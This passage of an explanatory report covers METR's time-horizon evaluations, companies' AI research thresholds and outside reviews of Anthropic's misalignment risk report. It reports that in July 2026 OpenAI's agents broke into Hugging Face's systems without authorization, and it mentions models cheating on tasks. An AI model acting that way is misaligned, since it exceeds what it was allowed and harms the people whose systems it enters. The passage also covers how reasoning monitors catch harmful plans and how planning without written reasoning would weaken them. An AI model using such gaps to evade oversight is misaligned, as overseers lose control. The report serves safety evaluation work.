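| The model couldn't easily sabotage safety or security work | OpenAI said it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work and that people had some oversight of security-critical uses |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit were reasonable | OpenAI gave METR confidential information |
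| Nothing would break the trend for six months | METR made its conclusion conditional on this |
| AI does worse at real work than on benchmarks | METR had seen this with earlier agents |

METR accepted OpenAI's statements without checking them independently. It also had very little time. It learned on November 12 that a bug might have affected the model, reran its tests, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published version. METR says the approval requirement didn't change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

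The assumption about a break in the trend is the hardest for an outside evaluator to defend. A developer may know months in advance that it is about to train a model with far more computing power, or that a new method works unusually well. METR said it hoped to work with developers to spot such changes early.

METR's assumption about real work has held up fairly well for AI research. Horizons are much shorter on OpenAI's own research tasks than on METR's tasks, and Naam finds a similar gap at Google. But the summer's break-ins showed that real targets can be easier than test targets, so the assumption gives a margin of safety for research automation that may not exist for hacking.

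### How the forecast turned out

METR has since measured horizons well beyond 20 hours. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon comes from AXRP.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Set revised in January |
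| Best models | November 2026 | About 40 hours | Set with much longer tasks |

METR's forecast seems to have held. It covered only OpenAI's models, so it didn't apply to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came close to the April worst case two months early. The January revision had also raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. If it raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, that model would have scored a little under eight hours on the original tasks.

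METR couldn't have told exactly when a model reached 20 hours, because in May it still couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours. The best models' horizons were at 40 hours in late November, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months they would have passed 20 hours around the start of August, after METR's six months had ended in May.

However, the method had stopped being reassuring much earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and was tested on the same tasks. If METR had also set its worst case for Claude Opus 4.5 at five times the measured horizon, the result would have been 24 hours. A developer that wanted to rely on a 20-hour limit for six more months would already have needed another argument, or evidence that a higher limit was safe.

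METR hadn't examined whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would act against its developer's wishes. It had also decided not to cover most kinds of sabotage inside AI companies, because it found it hard to say which kinds an assessment should include. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without first becoming able to run independently or make researchers ten times as fast, the two dangers METR was tracking. The attack doesn't refute METR's forecast, which had expired and concerned other events, but it shows that an AI can do serious unauthorized things before it reaches either danger.

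### What METR relies on now

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR listed the model's time horizon as evidence, along with outside research, early results from unreleased tests and information Anthropic shared privately. It hadn't measured the time horizon for this review, and used it as general background on what the model could do and how often the model cheated.

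METR's next major assessment, of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered means, motive and opportunity. An agent has the means if it is able to do something harmful, a motive if it might try, and an opportunity if the company's safeguards might not stop it. A time horizon is evidence only about means, and METR used much more than horizons to assess even that. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists six benchmarks, information about how the companies used their agents, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

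The part about opportunity depended heavily on how models reasoned at the time. The companies' most capable models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so software that read this reasoning had a good chance of catching a plan to cause harm. A model that could plan without writing out its reasoning would weaken this protection, even with the same time horizon.

METR had better access for this assessment than for earlier ones, but it still depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public about it. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions, partly because it needs good relationships with the companies.

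METR has also treated a lack of public reports as evidence that a model is safe. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of them. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence for a model that customers have used for three months, but weak evidence for one that only the developer's staff have used. METR most wants to assess models that are still at that internal stage, before they cause harm.

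By September, METR was assessing effects directly. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) considered whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten working days and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. It did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

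### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Its reasons included that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

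Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and in Anthropic's evidence that it had trained the models to behave well. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

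This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't redact anything. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the internal version.

Jurkovic and colleagues argue, much as METR did about OpenAI in 2025, that the AI isn't yet able to do enough harm. That argument will weaken as models improve, even if nothing else changes. Good safeguards or well-founded trust in a model's aims might keep the risk low as its abilities grow, but the group found the evidence for those much less convincing. Their agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic can't assume it will extend to the next generation.

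### From hours of work to the pace of progress

Anthropic once used task length in its safety policy. The October 2024 version set a checkpoint at AI that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it meant that Anthropic should be close to having stronger security in place, not that the model was dangerous. The policy's thresholds for AI research were the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or to dramatically speed up AI progress.

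Anthropic's models passed through that range quickly. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 80 minutes in May 2025, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 also did so well on most of Anthropic's automated research tests that, according to the company's report on the model, the tests could no longer show it was below the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher. METR criticized that survey too, because it included few people, its answer options weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no".

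In August 2026 Anthropic updated its threshold for AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the new level as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said it hadn't reached that level but was less confident in this judgment.

A threshold based on how much AI speeds up research describes the change people are worried about. Task length doesn't reliably track that change. An AI might do eight-hour tasks and barely speed up research, because researchers spend most of their time on something else, or it might speed up research a lot by doing thousands of short tasks. A task-based test also stops being useful once models pass it.

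OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already set thresholds without using task length. The table lists the levels in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework alongside Anthropic's levels.

| Company | Level for AI research | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 checkpoint | AI does a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks | Task length |
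| Anthropic, August 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as before AI began to accelerate it | Effect |
| OpenAI, "High" | The effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Effect |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Ability or effect |
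| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Ability to replace people |

These levels are much further apart than they look. Cotra's model, used to interpret METR's findings at Anthropic, implies that researchers have to work roughly six to nine times as fast before overall progress doubles. Anthropic's new threshold may therefore be close to METR's danger level of researchers working ten times as fast. For overall progress to become five times as fast, as in one version of OpenAI's "Critical" level, the model implies that researchers would have to work about 50 to 80 times as fast. The model is too simple to take those figures literally, but a company could clearly be well past Anthropic's level and still far below OpenAI's.

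AI's effects on the pace of progress are also hard to measure. METR's best estimate in October put Anthropic's progress right at the new threshold, with a wide margin of error. METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled in speed, AI alone would then account for only a 1.8-fold speedup, so a company could say it was still below the threshold. Even with access to Anthropic's private data, METR could say only that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

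A model's effects also appear only after people have started using it. If a company waits until research has doubled in speed, the models causing the change will already be in use. A test of the model itself can at least be run beforehand.

Even a precise threshold offers little protection if the company is free to decide, after a model crosses it, how to respond. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

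### Reassurance, a prompt or a threshold?

Task length has worked best as grounds for reassurance when models were far below the level of concern. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the whole confidence interval was below six hours, and the worst-case projection for the following months could have been almost 50% higher without reaching the 20-hour limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 hours, well below the limit, to 66 hours, more than three times the limit, so METR could have concluded very little from the same argument.

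At best, a short time horizon is reassuring only about harms that require an AI to complete long tasks by itself. OpenAI was right not to treat GPT-5's short horizon as a reason to skip biological safeguards.

Task length makes a poor threshold for the same reasons. Companies began adding biological safeguards when horizons were one to two hours. Models took over a weakly defended network in April 2026, when METR's best measurements were around 12 hours. Anthropic's research may have already doubled in speed when horizons reached about 40 hours. No single number of hours would have been the right threshold for all three. It also has to be possible to measure whether a model has reached the threshold, and METR's tests had run out of hard tasks before models reached 20 hours.

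A task-length threshold doesn't have to be as accurate if it only triggers closer testing. If an evaluator starts testing for hacking or research automation a few months too early, it loses some staff time. A company that holds back a model or adds expensive safeguards that early may lose far more, so it has much more reason to dispute the measurement. Anthropic's old two-to-eight-hour checkpoint roughly served this purpose, and it came usefully early, before the company's models could take over a simulated network or greatly speed up its research.

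An evaluator could use METR's method to project the worst-case time horizon six months ahead, and stop counting a model's horizon as evidence of safety once that projection passed 20 hours. The developer would then have to show by other means that the model couldn't cause each kind of harm or, if it could, that its safeguards would work. This requirement would have first applied to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, five months before a model first took over one of AISI's simulated networks and eight months before the attack on Hugging Face.
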